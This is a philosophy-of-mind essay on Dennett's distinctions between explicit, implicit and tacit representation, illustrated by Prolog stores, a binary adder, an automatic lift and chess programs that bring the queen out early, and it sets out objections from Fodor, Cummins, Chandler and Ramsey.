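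Chandler doubts that implicit information can explain behaviour unless it is also potentially explicit, and he thinks the Trafalgar Square case doesn't show that it can. The four men give the same answer because each can derive the sentence about the Frenchman when asked. He therefore treats it as a case of dispositional belief, a readiness to arrive at a belief when prompted. He also finds Dennett's defence of the category in "Styles of Mental Representation" unclear, and suggests suspending judgement until someone provides a clear example.

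In its original order, with the long rule first, the Prolog program entails that there is a route from a to c but can't derive it. If someone deletes the street from b to c, the route no longer follows. When the user asks the same question again, Prolog goes through exactly the same steps and gets stuck in the same way, because it never reaches the streets in either case. Here, whether the store implies the answer makes no difference to what the system does.

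A defender of the category could point out that Cn(B) sometimes explains failures. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's fifth postulate, which concerns parallel lines, from the other four. Nineteenth-century geometers discovered that it doesn't follow from them, so nobody reasoning correctly could have succeeded. This explains the failure well, whatever anybody's memory or speed. But the explanation relies on the postulate being outside Cn(B), whereas Chandler asked for a sentence inside Cn(B) that explains something even though the system can't derive it.

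So his objection seems right about behaviour, but implication still matters for judging a reasoner. Someone who accepts the axioms and denies Pythagoras's theorem has made a mistake, even if the proof is beyond them. In that sense Cn(B) describes what a store commits its owner to.

The objection may also apply to sentences that a system could derive but hasn't yet, because they have no effects either. Fodor drew that conclusion and, as Steiner explains, held that dispositional beliefs can help describe behaviour but don't cause it.

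In 1893 the German logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a work meant to derive arithmetic from a few axioms of logic. The axioms implied a contradiction. The derivation is short, and Frege could certainly have carried it out, so the contradiction was potentially explicit for him all along. But it had no visible effect on him until 1902, when Bertrand Russell sent him the derivation while the second volume was at the printer's. Frege hurriedly added an appendix admitting a problem with one of his axioms.

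Even so, Frege's ability to derive the contradiction supports a prediction that the mere fact that his axioms implied it doesn't. Anyone who knew his axioms and abilities in 1893 could have predicted that he would derive it if asked the right question. No one could make such a prediction about a computer and the remote digit of pi, because no question would make the computer produce the digit.

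## Tacit representation

A Prolog system needs a process that uses its facts and rules, and adding another sentence to the list won't supply that process. Lewis Carroll presented this problem as a comic dialogue in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895).

### The tortoise and the chess player

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple step from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
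- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it should accept Z. Achilles answers that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise tells him to write that down as a further premise, C, and accepts it. It then asks why it should accept Z now that it accepts A, B and C. Achilles has to add another premise, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he is still adding premises.

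Every line Achilles adds is true, but none gets the Tortoise any closer to Z, because drawing a conclusion is something a reasoner does. A computer could get stuck in the same way if it stored "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" but had no procedure for drawing conclusions. If a programmer added the sentence "from P, and if P then Q, conclude Q", the computer would still be unable to conclude that the match is off.

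Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that people act intelligently by first thinking of the right rule and then following it. Ryle objected that people can also think of rules intelligently or stupidly. A chess player may know one maxim that supports attacking in a given position and another that supports protecting her king. If choosing well between them required consulting a third maxim, she would need a fourth to choose the third, and so on without end, so she would never move. Ryle concluded that some intelligent activities are neither "intellectual operations nor yet effects of intellectual operations" (quoted in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*). They are exercises of knowing how, which he thought could not be reduced to knowing that something is the case.

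Fodor replied that computers show how the regress can end. A computer may look up an instruction at every step, but it doesn't look up a further instruction on how to carry out the first one. Engineers built its circuits so that the pattern for "add" activates the adding circuit. The regress therefore stops one level down, and everything above that level could still be explicit. This seems right, and it means that Ryle's argument shows that chess players can't consult a maxim for everything they do, but leaves open whether they consult any.

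In "Styles of Mental Representation", Dennett credits Ryle with the point that tacit know-how comes first: a system can use explicit representations only if it has some know-how that it doesn't look up. Dennett's definition of explicit representation implies this, because it requires both a formula and a mechanism for reading it. If that mechanism worked by reading a second formula, that formula would need a reader too.

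Dennett had been Ryle's student, but he asked what know-how looks like inside a machine, a question Ryle avoided. As Dennett points out in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Ryle was interested in what people do and left it to others to find out how brains make it possible. Dennett's answer broadened Ryle's idea. Bäckström and Gustafsson stress that Ryle took skill and habit to be different in kind. A climber on an icy ridge adjusts each step to the rock, whereas a soldier on parade makes the same movement every time. Dennett's tacit category includes both skill and habit, as well as the abilities of a pocket calculator.

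### Inside the calculator

The device that adds in binary has one small circuit for each column. Engineers call such a circuit a full adder. It has three inputs: a digit from each of the two numbers (A and B) and the carry from the column to its right (C). A common design uses five gates, which are tiny circuits that each turn two signals into one:

- Gate 1 outputs 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1.
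- Gate 2 outputs 1 if A and B are both 1.
- Gate 3 outputs 1 if exactly one of gate 1 and C is 1. Its output is the column's digit in the answer.
- Gate 4 outputs 1 if gate 1 and C are both 1.
- Gate 5 outputs 1 if gate 2 or gate 4 does. Its output is the carry to the next column.

To work out 3 + 1, the device adds 11 and 01:

| Column | A | B | C | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 (digit) | Gate 4 | Gate 5 (carry) |
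|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the digits from left to right gives 100, which is 4.

Both gates are simple and work without looking anything up. Gate 2 behaves like two switches in a row on a wire, where current gets through only if both are closed. Gate 1 behaves like a staircase light with a switch on each floor, where flipping either switch turns the light on or off.

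The signals that pass between a calculator's gates are tokens, like the input and output digits, but none of them expresses "1 and 1 make 10" or the rule for carrying. In a passage Spitzer quotes, Dennett says a calculator has the "dispositional competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions". The rules of arithmetic guided the engineers when they connected the gates, and on Dennett's account the calculator represents those rules tacitly.

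The engineers could instead have stored each column's answers in a small memory. Three inputs have only eight possible combinations, so eight lines could hold every answer, including a line for inputs 1, 0 and 1 that reads "digit 0, carry 1". Many programmable chips work like this. The facts about single columns are then explicit, because each has its own token and a circuit reads it. But that circuit selects the right line by its wiring. The engineers could replace the selector with another table, but that table would need its own selector.

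Breaking a connection inside a column affects fewer sums than cutting the carry wire between columns. If the connection from gate 4 to gate 5 breaks in the middle column, the device gives 0 for 3 + 1 but still gives 4 for 2 + 2 and 6 for 3 + 3, because in those two sums the middle column's carry comes from gate 2. To find the fault, an engineer would have to look for the broken connection, because the device contains no false sentence about addition.

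### The lift at the weekend

A calculator's tacit information lasts as long as its wiring. Dennett also described a shorter-lived kind. His example was an automatic lift that switches between one program for working days and another for nights and weekends.

Suppose a lift has one program for working days and another for weekends, and a clock switches between them. The working-day program sends the empty lift back to the ground floor after every trip, because people are arriving all the time, and the weekend program leaves it wherever it last stopped. On Saturday the lift behaves as it should, but neither program contains a token of "it is the weekend" or checks what day it is. Dennett called this transient tacit representation, because the information is built only into the way the system works at the moment.

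The switch is physical and its position corresponds to the day of the week, but it is not a token under Dennett's definition because no program reads it. It only selects which program runs. If the engineers instead wrote one program with the line "if the day is marked as a weekend, stay put" and stored the mark in memory, the mark would be explicit, because the program would read it.

For a single lift, the choice between these designs hardly matters, but Dennett thought that explicit tokens would be the better design as systems became more complicated. Suppose the lift has to respond to ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is the weekend, whether there is a fire drill and whether someone is moving furniture. Giving every combination its own program would take 1,024 programs. With explicit tokens, the lift needs ten marks in memory and one program that checks the relevant ones. The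 heating and the lights could use the same marks instead of each needing its own clock and switch.

Dennett also imagined a system of many routines, each triggered by a perceived cue. An animal might freeze when a shadow passes over it and approach when it smells food. Without an internal record, one routine can't use what another has picked up unless something connects the two directly. A stored token lets the shadow affect how the animal responds to food ten minutes later. Computer scientists of the period generally agreed that stored facts make complex systems more efficient and flexible. Dennett thought, however, that the meanings such tokens have for the machinery would concern the machinery itself, such as which memory address to go to or which operation to carry out next.

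### Polanyi's sense

Many people know the word "tacit" from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used it in a different sense. He observed that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of a witness who can't describe a face but can put together a likeness from the police's stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines.

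Polanyi's tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder can't put into words, whereas Dennett's category concerns how a system holds information. Knowledge can be tacit in one sense but not the other. The witness can't describe the face, but her brain may well contain an explicit representation of it. And somebody who learned a rule of German grammar at school may be able to recite it, although years of speaking German have made the rule part of how she talks and she no longer consults it.

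### What the word covers

Dennett admitted in "Styles of Mental Representation" that he had given "tacit" only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had pointed to examples and relied on readers to see what they had in common. Chandler finds the examples too varied for that to work. In one, a calculator follows a rule. Elsewhere Dennett writes of information about an environment that is implicit in the way a creature is organised, and other cases look like goals. Dennett also rarely says whether a system believes what it tacitly represents, wants it or stands in some other relation to it.

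Chandler therefore proposes his own definitions, based on function. Suppose a trait has the function of producing some effect, and works properly only in certain circumstances. If nothing in the organism has the function of checking for those circumstances and triggering the trait only when they hold, the organism tacitly believes that they hold.

The definition also works for the lift, if we allow machines as well as organisms. The weekend program's function is to avoid pointless trips without keeping people waiting, and it does that only if few people use the building at weekends. Nothing checks whether this is true. The lift therefore tacitly believes that the building is nearly empty. If the engineers installed a counter at the door, and the weekend program ran only when the count was low, Chandler would say that the lift believed this explicitly.

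Tacit desire works similarly. Some fungi feed on roundworms. When a worm rubs against the fungus, the fungus grows a small loop that strangles the worm. Nothing in the fungus stands for a dead worm, but the loop is for killing worms, so Chandler says that the fungus tacitly wants the worm dead.

These definitions are much more precise than Dennett's pointing to examples, but they don't fit his main example, the calculator, well. Chandler counts the truth of a rule among the circumstances that a system relies on, because if the rule were different, the system would have to work differently. This makes sense for Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. It is harder to apply to the calculator, because the truths of arithmetic couldn't have been different.

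A second problem is that "tacit" covers both behaviour that merely conforms to a rule and procedures that somebody has written into a program. In the hospital's prescribing program, the rule for refusing an order that matches a recorded allergy is a line of code, which a programmer can find and change from "refuse" to "warn". The calculator has no such line for carrying, so an engineer would have to rewire every column to change how it carries. A rubber band has neither a line of code nor a design based on a rule about stretching. Yet all three conform to a rule without consulting a token of it.

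Programmers call information written into a program as facts declarative, and information written as instructions procedural. In 1975 the computer scientist Terry Winograd described this as artificial intelligence's version of the old distinction between knowing that and knowing how. Dennett's account has no separate category for such procedures.

Cummins's question about which system a token belongs to gives Dennett part of an answer, because the line of code is explicit for the interpreter and tacit for the prescribing program. This doesn't help with a device without an interpreter, such as a chip with a separate circuit for each rule. The chip is more like the program than like the rubber band, and calling it tacit doesn't explain why. The philosopher Martin Davies tried to mark the difference by asking whether a common mechanism handles all the cases that fall under a rule.

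### Planets and crickets

A planet follows Kepler's laws. For example, the line from the planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The planet contains no token of this law but follows it because of the way the solar system works. If that were enough for tacit representation, planets would tacitly represent Kepler's laws, a conclusion nobody wants to accept.

Fodor could easily exclude planets, because he held that beliefs are explicit representations that help to cause behaviour, and no state that represents Kepler's laws helps to cause a planet's motion. Dennett can't use this argument, because it would exclude the calculator too.

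Chandler answers that a planet's motion has no function. The motion doesn't exist because of anything it achieves, so there is nothing the planet could rely on Kepler's laws to achieve. The calculator has a function because engineers gave it one, and the fungus has one because loops that caught worms helped earlier fungi to reproduce.

Spitzer's conditions also exclude planets, though she doesn't discuss that case. She takes the conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke doesn't have the function of carrying that information.

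Spitzer's best example is a cricket. Research by Barbara Webb suggests that a female cricket finds a singing male of her own species by a simpler method than recognising the song, working out where it comes from and planning a route. Her breathing tube transmits sound best at the frequency of her species' song, and each burst of song sets off a short episode of turning and walking. Because the male repeats his song, she can correct her course on the way. Andy Clark concluded that she has nothing worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that Clark has ruled out only explicit representations. She argues that the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate, and that natural selection gave it that function.

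A system's function also helps settle which rule it represents. Chandler discusses a small neural network by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky that answers questions about electrical circuits in accordance with Ohm's law. A network that has learned from a limited number of examples will probably only approximate the law. If it gives 5.9 volts where the law gives 6, why should we say that it tacitly knows Ohm's law, instead of the slightly different formula it actually computes? Chandler answers that the network's function is to get Ohm's law right, so the 5.9 is a mistake.

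Other attempts to limit the category are too strict or too loose. Dretske allows tacit beliefs only where they link states that already have content. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever when a red light flashes has an internal state for the light and another for wanting food, but none for "pressing the lever brings food". Dretske counts that belief as tacit because it is built into the connection between the other two states. This restriction rules out tacit beliefs in planets, but Chandler thinks it is stricter than Dennett would want.

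Robert Hadley's 1995 definition is too broad. Roughly, he counts information as implicit in a system if somebody could derive it from a true description of the system and the principles of science. Chandler objects that, on this definition, tyre marks on a dead animal would represent the make of the tyre.

If functions come from history, as Chandler is inclined to think, then the appeal to function implies that a calculator formed by accident would represent nothing, even if every gate matched those of a factory-made one. People who care about how a device works may find this hard to accept.

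### Is a disposition a representation?

In *Tacit representation and its problems*, a chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) criticizes the category itself. He finds it hard to define because it covers varied cases. In all of them, theorists credit a system with "tacitly" representing information because of what it is disposed to do. Ramsey thinks that this adds nothing to the description of the disposition.

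Ramsey's argument rests on what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who says that something is a representation has to explain how it functions as one, and how its meaning is relevant to what it does. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, quotes Ramsey's comparison with a biologist who says that a certain structure is a pump and, when asked how it pumps, answers that it absorbs a chemical. This describes a sponge rather than a pump, because a pump has to move something from one place to another.

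Ramsey argues that theorists of tacit representation make the same mistake. They can point only to a mechanism that reliably produces certain behaviour, and by that standard photocopiers know how to collate paper, and a vase represents the fact that it will break if somebody hits it hard enough.

*Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of Ramsey's book, contains a related argument. A theory that explains a mental capacity without representations would have to describe an internal mechanism that produces the capacity. But if any such mechanism tacitly represents the know-how behind the capacity, the theory is representational after all. No theory of how a mind works could then count against the claim that minds work by representing things, which was supposed to be an interesting claim that might turn out to be false.

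Requiring a function rules out the vase, since vases aren't for breaking. It doesn't rule out the photocopier, which engineers designed to collate. Spitzer says that the calculator's circuits have, by design, the function of carrying information about how to do arithmetic. But the engineers gave them the function of doing arithmetic, which is different. As Ramsey points out in his criticism of Dretske, a gun's firing pin also has a function, but it doesn't represent anything.

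Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, give a different defence of neural networks. Ramsey accepts that a model can represent, because its parts stand in for parts of what it models. A family tree on paper represents a family in this way, and people can use it to work out relationships they were never told about. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez point to a network Geoffrey Hinton built in 1986, which learned facts about a family and could then infer relationships it had not learned. They argue that the relations between the network's internal patterns had come to match the relations between the people, so the network contained a model of the family, just as a family tree on paper does.

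Ramsey had replied to arguments of this kind that finding such patterns in a network doesn't show that they serve as representations there. The family network is a fairly good case against him, because the match helps to explain how it got the new answers right. But this defence gives little support to tacit representation. If a pattern of activation stands in for Aunt Mary in later steps, it is close to being an explicit token, whereas the calculator's gates don't stand in for anything in this way.

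In his review *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Gualtiero Piccinini questions almost every step of the main argument in Ramsey's book, but agrees that tacit representation, in which no vehicle carries the content, isn't genuine representation. In a comment below the review, Ramsey said he was defending representation against a "creeping deflationism" on which representation is everywhere.

Dennett's best reply is probably to keep the category of tacit know-how but stop calling it "representation". His use of the regress needs only something that works without anybody or anything reading it, and Ramsey's plain dispositions are enough for that. The category still has content, because a calculator that has the rules of addition only tacitly has no entry to correct if it goes wrong, and it can't use the rules as premises for working out anything else.

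Giving up the word "representation" for tacit cases also fits the requirement that a representation can be right or wrong about something. When the connection between gates 4 and 5 breaks, the calculator gives false answers. But those answers are explicit tokens on its display, and it is hard to find anything in the wiring itself that has become false.

The lift is a harder case for Ramsey. If a public holiday falls on a Monday, the clock selects the working-day program and the lift keeps returning to an empty ground floor. Every part of it works, but its setting is wrong about the day. The setting is literally a relay switch, and Ramsey would reply that it is nothing more. He could add that a tree planted for its shade casts a shadow that depends on the sun's position without representing it. But the lift's setting, unlike the shadow, can be wrong about what it supposedly represents.

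## The chess program that gets its queen out early

A few years before he described the lift with a separate weekend program, Dennett published a similar example about a chess program, which Fodor thought important enough to answer.

The designer of a chess program once criticised a rival program to Dennett by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The queen is the strongest piece in chess, and beginners like to use it at once. Good players usually wait, because the opponent can attack an early queen with knights, bishops and pawns. Each attack brings one of the opponent's pieces to a useful square, while the queen's owner spends a move retreating. The designer's remark was useful because one could usually count on chasing the rival program's queen around the board.

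The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit resulted from other things the program computed. Dennett called it emergent "in an entirely innocent way" and saw no reason to expect a more direct relation between people's beliefs and the processes in their heads.

The story was aimed at Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, because the ascription of belief worked even though no symbol corresponded to the belief. Nor could Fodor treat it like the belief that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. Someone asked about zebras forms the thought and then answers, whereas the chess program seems to play by the thought about its queen in game after game without ever forming it.

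### How a program could get the habit

Cummins asked what mechanism could be at work inside such a program, which he named CHESS. He found several possibilities, and "it thinks it should" describes some of them much better than others.

He considered one of them likely but boring. Suppose CHESS has an instruction to set itself the goal "deploy the currently highest rated piece" whenever a certain circumstance arises. The circumstance tends to arise early in the game, when the highest rated piece is the queen. CHESS then builds the goal "deploy the queen" in its memory and acts on it, although the instruction doesn't mention queens. Programmers can easily write such an instruction by accident. If the rival program worked like this, the designer's remark was a fair description of it, at least while the goal was in memory. Only the word "early" is out of place, because it describes when CHESS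 has the goal, not the goal itself.

Cummins sets that case aside, because Dennett evidently meant a program that never builds such a goal. His next suggestion concerns the order in which a program does things. A program that looks for faults in a circuit might check the capacitors only after it has found that the power supply works. Whenever it is checking capacitors, the power supply has already passed its test, so the program doesn't need to record that. Cummins calls this information control-implicit. It isn't implicit in Dennett's sense, because no stored sentence entails it.

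A chess programmer might hold the queen back by having the program, CHESS, consider the least valuable pieces first and turn to a more valuable one only if it has found no acceptable move so far. But if the programmer was thinking of the later stages of the game and counted only aggressive moves as acceptable, CHESS will get to the queen much too soon, because few moves are aggressive in the opening.

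Suppose CHESS accepts a move only if the piece it moves will then attack at least two enemy pieces or pawns. It is playing White, and the game begins 1.e4 e5, meaning that each player moves the pawn in front of the king forward two squares. (The letter gives the column, from a on White's left to h, and the number gives the row, counting from White's side.) CHESS could now play d4 with the queen's pawn, Nf3 with a knight, or Bc4 with a bishop, but each of these attacks only one pawn, and no other pawn, knight or bishop move attacks more. With the queen on h5, CHESS would attack three pawns, so it plays Qh5.

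At this moment CHESS has in effect decided that only a queen move will do, and it seems reasonable to say it thinks so. It is less reasonable to say it thinks it should get its queen out early, because it has no view about the opening in general and its programmer wanted the opposite.

The habit may also depend partly on the opponents. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that say only when to turn left or right and how many junctions and houses to count. They lead a driver to one particular house, but she couldn't work out the address from them without consulting a map or driving the route. If she also had similar directions to his friend Paul's house, she couldn't even tell from the two lists whether the men lived in the same place. Cummins calls the information domain-implicit because it is partly in the directions and partly in the streets.

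Now suppose CHESS has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents respond to them in much the same way each time, until CHESS can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Against weak players, who respond differently, CHESS might not bring its queen out early. Cummins thinks the designer's remark is misleading here, because neither CHESS nor its programmer thinks anything about early queen moves. If anyone has the goal of getting the queen out, it is the opponent. Still, the flaw is in the program in the way that the address is in the directions, so it would be wrong to blame the opponents for it.

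Finally, CHESS might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen" and execute it. This instruction comes closest to the wording of the designer's remark, but Cummins still rejects the remark. The programmer believed that the queen should come out early, but CHESS executes the instruction without representing it. If CHESS could learn and lost a thousand games through early queen moves, it might change its estimates of positions, but it would have no opinion about queens to revise.

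People often reply that CHESS has procedural knowledge, or know-how, that the queen should come out early. Cummins objects that nobody attributes know-how to a rubber band. His objection is weaker than it looks, since CHESS, unlike a rubber band, represents the state of a game and acts on that representation. But the representation gives us a reason to say that CHESS thinks the game has just begun, which is not by itself a reason to say that it thinks anything about where its queen should be.

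### Three programs that play the same move

A program simple enough to check by hand can tend to get its queen out early without any of these mechanisms. One such program, the counting program, tries each legal move on an internal board and counts the legal moves White would have if it could move again immediately. It plays the move with the highest count and breaks ties alphabetically. The rule makes some sense because pieces with more available moves are usually better placed.

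After 1.e4 e5, White has 29 legal moves. These are the counts for some of them:

| White's move | Legal moves White would then have |
|---|---|
| Qg4 | 39 |
| Qh5 | 39 |
| Qf3 | 38 |
| d4 | 38 |
| Bc4 | 33 |
| Nf3 | 27 |

The queen has 4 moves from its starting square and 14 from g4. Moving it there also gives the king one more square and takes one move away from a pawn, so the total number of available moves rises by 10. Nf3, which most good players would choose, blocks both the queen and a pawn.

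The counting program therefore plays Qg4. If the game begins 1.d4 d5 instead, it plays Qd3, which leaves 42 moves, while the next best move, e4, leaves 38. Its method gives no special weight to the queen. A spectator who saw these two openings would probably say that it thinks it should get its queen out early.

Two other programs play the same moves. The rule program keeps a short list of priorities in memory, and the top line is "develop first: queen". Until the queen has left its starting square, the program reads this line, finds the legal moves of the piece it names, and uses the count only to choose among them. The table program has a list of openings, in which one line gives Qg4 after 1.e4 e5 and another gives Qd3 after 1.d4 d5.

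The three programs hold their preferences in different ways, and editing them makes the difference visible:

- In the rule program, we can change "queen" to "knight" in the top line. It then plays Nc3 after 1.e4 e5 and Nf3 after 1.d4 d5, so one edit has changed its openings in general.
- In the table program, we can change Qg4 to Nf3 in the line for 1.e4 e5. The program still plays Qd3 after 1.d4 d5, because each opening has its own line.
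- In the counting program, there is no line about developing the queen to change. We can stop it counting the queen's moves, and it then plays d4 after 1.e4 e5 and e4 after 1.d4 d5. But the count governs every move of the game, so the program also stops caring whether its queen gets trapped later on.

We can tell the counting program from the rule program without looking inside them. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, White's knight blocks the queen, and the only legal queen move is Qe2. The rule program plays Qe2. The counting program plays d4, which leaves White 36 moves, while Qe2 leaves only 27. Watching ordinary openings would not separate the programs, because the queen's best squares are open there.

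The rule program satisfies Dennett's definition of explicit representation, and the designer's remark describes it well, but the program knows less than the remark may suggest. Cummins makes a similar point by comparing a person who has learned to check the plug when an appliance won't start with one who believes that unplugged appliances don't start and has to work out what to do. Their knowledge differs, and they make different mistakes. A player who believed that an early queen beats weak opponents could work out that the queen should stay at home against a strong one. The rule program can't, because it has the advice without the reason for it.

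### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He accepted that the program operates on the principle about the queen without any symbol for it. He also rejected the reply that the program must at least have symbols for the more detailed rules that produce the habit, because engineers can build any such rules into a machine's circuits.

Fodor restricted what the language of thought hypothesis requires. Chemists say that water is H2O, and the impurities in rivers don't refute them, because chemistry itself explains which samples are pure. Fodor thought his theory could pick out its own core cases in the same way. It holds that thinking is a series of events in which one symbol brings about the next, so whenever having a thought is one of those events, there must be a symbol for that thought. His slogan, which Chandler quotes and disputes, was "No Intentional Causation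 without Explicit Representation". Intentional causation means that a thought has effects because of what it is about. Beliefs that we ascribe to a system where no such event occurs are derivative cases, and they are compatible with the theory.

For a chess program, this means that the position of the pieces has to be explicit, because the program computes over positions, but the rules that take it from one position to the next need not be. "Get the queen out early" needs a symbol only if consulting that rule is a step in what the program does. The rule program consults it and so contains the symbol, while the counting program does not, and Fodor assumed the same of the program in Dennett's story.

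This reply gives a reason for treating the queen habit as derivative, and it could turn out to be false, so it is more than a way of dodging the counterexample. Fodor's theory would be wrong if somebody found a machine in which a thought without a symbol caused the next thought.

The reply is less convincing for the program that executes "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen". The instruction causes the queen to move through a condition and an action that an observer can state in words. Fodor has to say that the instruction is a law governing the program's thoughts and isn't itself one of them. A programmer could turn it into a thought, without changing any move in any game, by moving it from the code into a list that the program reads. This might suggest to Dennett that the distinction has little to do with what the program thinks. The best answer is Cummins's point about systems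 that have to change their own rules.

### Whether the ascription is true anyway

For Dennett, the program thinks it should get its queen out early if it reliably behaves that way, given what else we can say it believes and wants. It need not contain a thought about its queen. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, explains this position through Dennett's comparison between beliefs and centres of gravity. A chair has a centre of gravity because it tips and falls as if its weight acted at that point, though sawing it open would reveal no special bit of wood there.

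Fodor could treat the chess program as an odd case at the edge of his theory, but Dennett thought such cases were typical. Klempner reports Dennett's suggestion that if people wrote down a thousand of their most ordinary beliefs, every one might turn out to be unstored. Any complicated system must store some elements, but Dennett saw no reason to expect those elements to be beliefs. The counting program, for example, stores the position of the pieces and, for a moment, the number 39. That number makes it choose Qg4, and no spectator would list "39" among its beliefs. The program shows that such a system is possible, though one invented example can't show that people are like it.

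Klempner thinks Fodor expected beliefs to be like cholera when they are more like depression. Cholera has one cause, a bacterium, whereas depression is a set of symptoms that can have many causes, even in one patient. The queen habit fits her description, because Cummins's cases and the three small programs produce much the same behavior by quite different means.

Klempner also attacks the idea that stored beliefs differ from unstored ones by being able to cause things. The philosopher Ned Block had suggested that many people have a stored record that the sun is 93 million miles away, but have never stored the belief that trees don't light up like fireflies. Klempner points out that both beliefs can affect behaviour. If a treasure hunt offers points for anything that lights up like a firefly, nobody brings back a tree. This is a good objection to sorting beliefs by what they could cause,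 but a weaker objection to Fodor. He can say that somebody who considers a tree during the hunt thinks that it won't do, and that this thought has a symbol. The counting program never has the corresponding thought about its queen, however long the game goes on.

Dennett (1988) complains in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* that Fodor praises the predictive power of everyday psychology, which his opponents had never denied, but gives no argument from this to the existence of inner symbols. Dennett did not mind Fodor trying the boldest theory first, since biologists had learned a great deal by treating genes as simple units written in DNA, even if the details turned out to be messier.

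Dennett's test can also count against the designer's remark when we apply it to the counting program. After 1.e4 e5 2.Qg4, Black can play Nf6, which attacks the queen. A player who thought the queen belonged in the middle of the board would presumably move it to safety. The counting program ignores threats and plays 3.d4, because that leaves 46 legal moves, and Black takes the queen. We can predict this blunder from "It thinks it should have as many moves as possible", and we can also predict d4 in the position where the knight blocks the queen. The remark about the queen is a rough substitute that works only for the first moves of ordinary games. The program in the story was evidently better than the counting program, since opponents could chase its queen for a while.

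Fodor wanted there to be a fact about what a creature really believes, beyond how it behaves and what its parts are for. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Dennett (1991) denied that a frog could fit the belief that p in all these respects and yet believe something else. Dennett's view works well enough for the counting program, because two positions are enough to show which description is better. But a program that executes the instruction about the queen and a program that reads the same rule from a list could play identically forever. From the intentional stance they believe the same thing, as the three adding devices did.

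### A wish that nobody gave it

Chandler thinks Fodor and Cummins both misdescribed the habit by treating it as know-how. He would say that the program tacitly wants its queen out early. There is some reason to call this a desire rather than a belief, since "should" sounds more like an instruction or a wish than a statement of fact. As with the fungus that strangles worms, the desire would lie in the purpose of the behaviour.

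Chandler then assumes that the programmer designed CHESS to bring the queen out early, and he describes Cummins's arrangement in which the program considers less valuable pieces first. But in Cummins's version the programmer chose that order to keep the queen at home, so bringing it out early was a side effect, not its purpose. If anything, Chandler's definition implies that this program tacitly wants its queen to stay at home. The same problem arises with the counting program, whose function, if it has one, is to find moves that leave White plenty of options.

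The account works best for the executed instruction, where somebody put the habit there on purpose. It could also work for a flaw that somebody later decided to keep. Suppose a company found that early queen moves beat most beginners quickly, and sold that version because of it. The habit would then exist partly because of what it achieves, so on the view of functions that Chandler favours, it would have acquired a function. The habit might acquire a function in a similar way in a neural network that learned chess from the results of its own games. This doesn't help with the original story, in which a rival designer was pointing out a weakness.

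### Which category fits

Dennett's four categories sort some of these versions easily. In the table, "the policy" is "get the queen out early".

| Version | How it holds the policy |
|---|---|
| CHESS builds the goal while running | "Deploy the queen" is potentially explicit beforehand and explicit once CHESS has built it |
| The rule program | Explicit |
| CHESS executes an instruction about the queen | Tacit for CHESS, explicit for an interpreter that reads the program |
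| The table program | Each move is explicit, but the policy is not |
| CHESS considers the queen last | None of the four |
| The counting program | None of the four |
| Opponents draw the queen out | None of the four |

The table program comes close to holding the policy implicitly. Every line in its table ends in an early queen move, but nothing in the table rules out other lines, so it does not follow that the program always brings its queen out early. If a programmer stored the premise that there are no other lines, the generalisation would be implicit. It would still not be potentially explicit, because the program can look up positions but cannot draw general conclusions from them.

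When CHESS considers the queen last, its search of queen moves tacitly carries the information that no smaller piece has an acceptable move, much as the lift's current program carries the information that it is the weekend. But that information concerns one position, whereas the habit of getting the queen out early is a pattern across many games.

The counting program's policy of getting its queen out early isn't tacit. The program often acts in accordance with the policy without consulting a token of it, but it drops the policy as soon as a knight blocks the queen. Its designer built in a preference for having many moves, and the early queen results from that preference and the way chess players set up the board. The policy isn't implicit either, because the preference is an instruction that the program executes, not a sentence in its store.

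When opponents draw the queen out, part of the explanation lies outside the program. CHESS and its usual opponents together could be said to tacitly hold the policy of getting the queen out early, but it would be odd to say that the pair thinks anything about queens.

Dennett described the rival program's habit as emerging from other processes. The versions in the last three rows of the table match this description best, so his own example probably fits none of the categories he published a few years later.

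## How to tell tacit knowledge from mere conformity

Two chess programs can always make the same moves even if one reads a rule about its queen and the other only executes it. An engineer can find the difference by inspecting the programs. The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same problem about speakers of a language, but in their case nobody has written the rules down or knows what to look for inside the speakers.

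Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished two relations between a rule and behaviour. A rule fits any behaviour that conforms to it, but it guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Quine was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers know the grammar of their language, although they are unaware of most of its rules and can't state them.

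Quine imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences, an old-fashioned one based on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first and boys at another learn it from the second, and in the end they all sound alike. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Native speakers of English also fit both grammars without being guided by either.

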